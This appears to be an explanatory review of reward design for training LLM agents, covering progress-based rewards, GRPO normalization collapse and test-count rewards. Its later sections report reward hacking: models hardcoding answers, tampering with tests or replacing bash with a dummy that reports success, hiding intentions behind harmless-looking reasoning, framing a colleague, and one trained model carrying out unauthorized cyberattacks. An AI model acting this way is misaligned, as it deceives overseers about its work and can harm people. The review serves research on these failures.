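The guarantee doesn't cover agents that pass only some of the time. Suppose one agent passes 30 percent of its attempts and ends the rest with Φ at 0. It earns 0.3 × 1.25 = 0.375 on average. Another agent passes only 20 percent but ends its failed attempts with Φ at 0.9, so it earns 0.2 × 1.25 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.43 on average. Training therefore favors the agent that passes less often.

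Hu and colleagues calculate how far this can go. If the less successful agent passes with probability p, it can earn more only if the other agent's pass rate is higher by less than

0.25 × (1 − p) / 1.25

which is at most 0.2. This limit offers little protection on hard tasks, where the whole pass rate may be below 0.2. Before training, the 27-billion-parameter model passed between 4 and 12 percent of its attempts on the three hardest benchmarks. An agent that passes one attempt in ten and otherwise achieves nothing earns 0.125. One that never passes but always gets slightly more than halfway earns more.

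Such extreme pairs are probably uncommon, since an agent that sometimes finishes a task usually makes some progress when it fails. The 27-billion-parameter model's pass rate also rose on all four benchmarks in the table, so any distortion was too small to cancel the gains from training.

Ranking passes above failures has no effect on an agent that has never passed, because its groups contain no passing attempts, so it learns only to raise Φ. Suppose one way of loading the data usually brings Φ to 0.69 but is so slow that the agent always runs out of space before finishing. A faster method usually stalls at 0.26 but could produce a complete database. Training favors the slow method, and the agent may abandon the fast one before it ever succeeds.

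### A tiny bonus that took over

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows that GRPO can fail badly when no attempt in a group succeeds. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, agents earned 10 for completing a task and a small bonus for improving their predictions of what they would observe next. The bonus was 0.1 times the change in prediction accuracy from one step to the next, so it could add at most 0.1 to an episode's reward.

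Even so, all 11 runs that kept this bonus under standard GRPO collapsed. In ALFWorld, prediction accuracy approached 100 percent while the success rate fell to about zero. The agents had settled into behavior with predictable results. The title refers to an old puzzle about why an agent that tries to avoid surprises doesn't stay in a dark room. The curious agents that watched television failed in the opposite way, by seeking out what they could not predict.

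Dividing by the standard deviation causes the collapse. Suppose two failed attempts earn bonuses of 0.02 and 0.04. The average is 0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so their advantages are −1 and 1. If the bonus is ten times smaller, the attempts earn 0.002 and 0.004, but their advantages are still −1 and 1. So when every attempt fails, shrinking the bonus does not reduce its influence.

Wang confirmed this by trying weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, which gave final success rates of 1, 0 and 1 percent. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, agents with the bonus and agents without it did equally well.

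Hu and colleagues discuss this result and argue that their method is safe because Φ measures real progress toward the correct answer. Prediction accuracy is a much worse measure of progress, since an agent can predict perfectly while doing nothing. But Hu's training recipe also appears to subtract the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation. That change alone prevented the collapse in Wang's experiments, so the accuracy of Φ may not be the only reason Tev's training remained stable.

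### Counting passed tests

A simpler measure of progress is the share of automated tests that the agent's work passes. Most software projects already have tests, whereas Tev requires someone to write a program that generates each type of task and its answer.

Hu and colleagues object that tests check only the final product and may not check the parts that matter most. Suppose nine tests check that a database has the right tables and columns, and a tenth checks the sales totals. An agent that creates the right tables but leaves them empty passes nine of the ten. In Tev's database task, an attempt with readable files and part of the table structure had a Φ of only 0.05.

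Test counts can penalize regression if a program runs the tests after every turn and subtracts reward when the number of passes falls. Hu and colleagues' claim that test counts cannot capture regression is true of a count taken once at the end. Compared with counts taken every turn, Φ would still have the advantages of covering intermediate stages and withholding credit for results built on faulty earlier work. How much these advantages help is unknown, because Hu and colleagues did not train an agent on test counts for comparison.

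Test counts are also an obvious target for cheating. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's review *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that write the expected answers into their code or tamper with the tests. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov designed coding tasks with varied tests so that no single trick would defeat them all. One of their models replaced bash, the program that ran the test commands, with a dummy that always reported success.

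Tev keeps its grading code away from the agent, which removes some of these opportunities. Developers can protect ordinary tests the same way, so this advantage isn't specific to progress measures.

### Do dense rewards prevent reward hacking?

Two surveys from 2026 give conflicting advice on this question. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, recommend more detailed rewards as a defense against reward hacking, which they argue happens because developers compress a complex goal into a single number. A model rewarded only for the right final answer can guess it and invent the reasoning. A process reward model can penalize the invalid steps, leaving fewer ways to earn reward without doing the work.

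Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, warn that every added reward gives the model something new to exploit. A model rewarded for careful reasoning may learn to insert phrases that sound logical. Designing accurate rewards for individual steps also requires expertise, while a reward for the final result is easier to specify and gives the model less to exploit.

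The surveys cover partly different failures. Checking only the final answer can't detect a lucky guess, and a model can learn to fool a scorer that grades its steps. Yang and colleagues acknowledge both problems and recommend developing reward shaping alongside protection against reward hacking.

The experiments by Cheng and colleagues support the warning more than the recommendation. Step scores made training faster, but the model learned to exploit them in every experiment that used them alone. A modest number of checked answers did more to prevent this than the minimum rule did. The benchmarks grade only final answers, so they can't show whether step scores made the reasoning more honest, the benefit the first survey emphasizes.

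Penalizing bad steps may also make them harder to detect. Yang and colleagues cite a study by Baker and colleagues in which models strongly penalized for undesirable reasoning learned to hide their intentions behind reasoning that looked harmless.

Tev avoids some of these problems by comparing files to a known answer instead of judging the agent's reasoning. This is possible only for tasks that a program can generate along with their solutions. Open-ended work, such as writing a useful research report, has no correct intermediate state to compare against, so developers have to rely on a model's judgment.

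### Wider misbehavior after reward hacking

A faulty reward may also affect how a model behaves outside the task. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce this with four open-weight models.

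Golechha and colleagues told the models about possible exploits, either in the prompt or through about 70,000 artificial documents. Most of the models learned to cheat, but how much they misbehaved in other ways varied considerably between models and training runs. Much of the increase in other misbehavior came from a single test of whether a model would frame a colleague, where the rate reached 65 percent in one run that used the documents. Training on the documents also made two of the models misbehave more before they had earned any reward for cheating.

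Yudelson and Ivanov trained two models without telling them about any exploits. Both cheated often, including in some unfamiliar environments, but showed almost no wider misbehavior on the tests from the Anthropic study. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that the documents may lead a model to treat cheating as part of a malicious character, whereas their models seem to have learned a collection of tricks. They add that their training may have been too short or too narrow to cause wider misbehavior.

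Qi, Wright and colleagues later trained a model that carried out unauthorized cyberattacks (*Training a misaligned reward seeker*). They consider reward hacking a plausible cause because the version they started from never carried out any.
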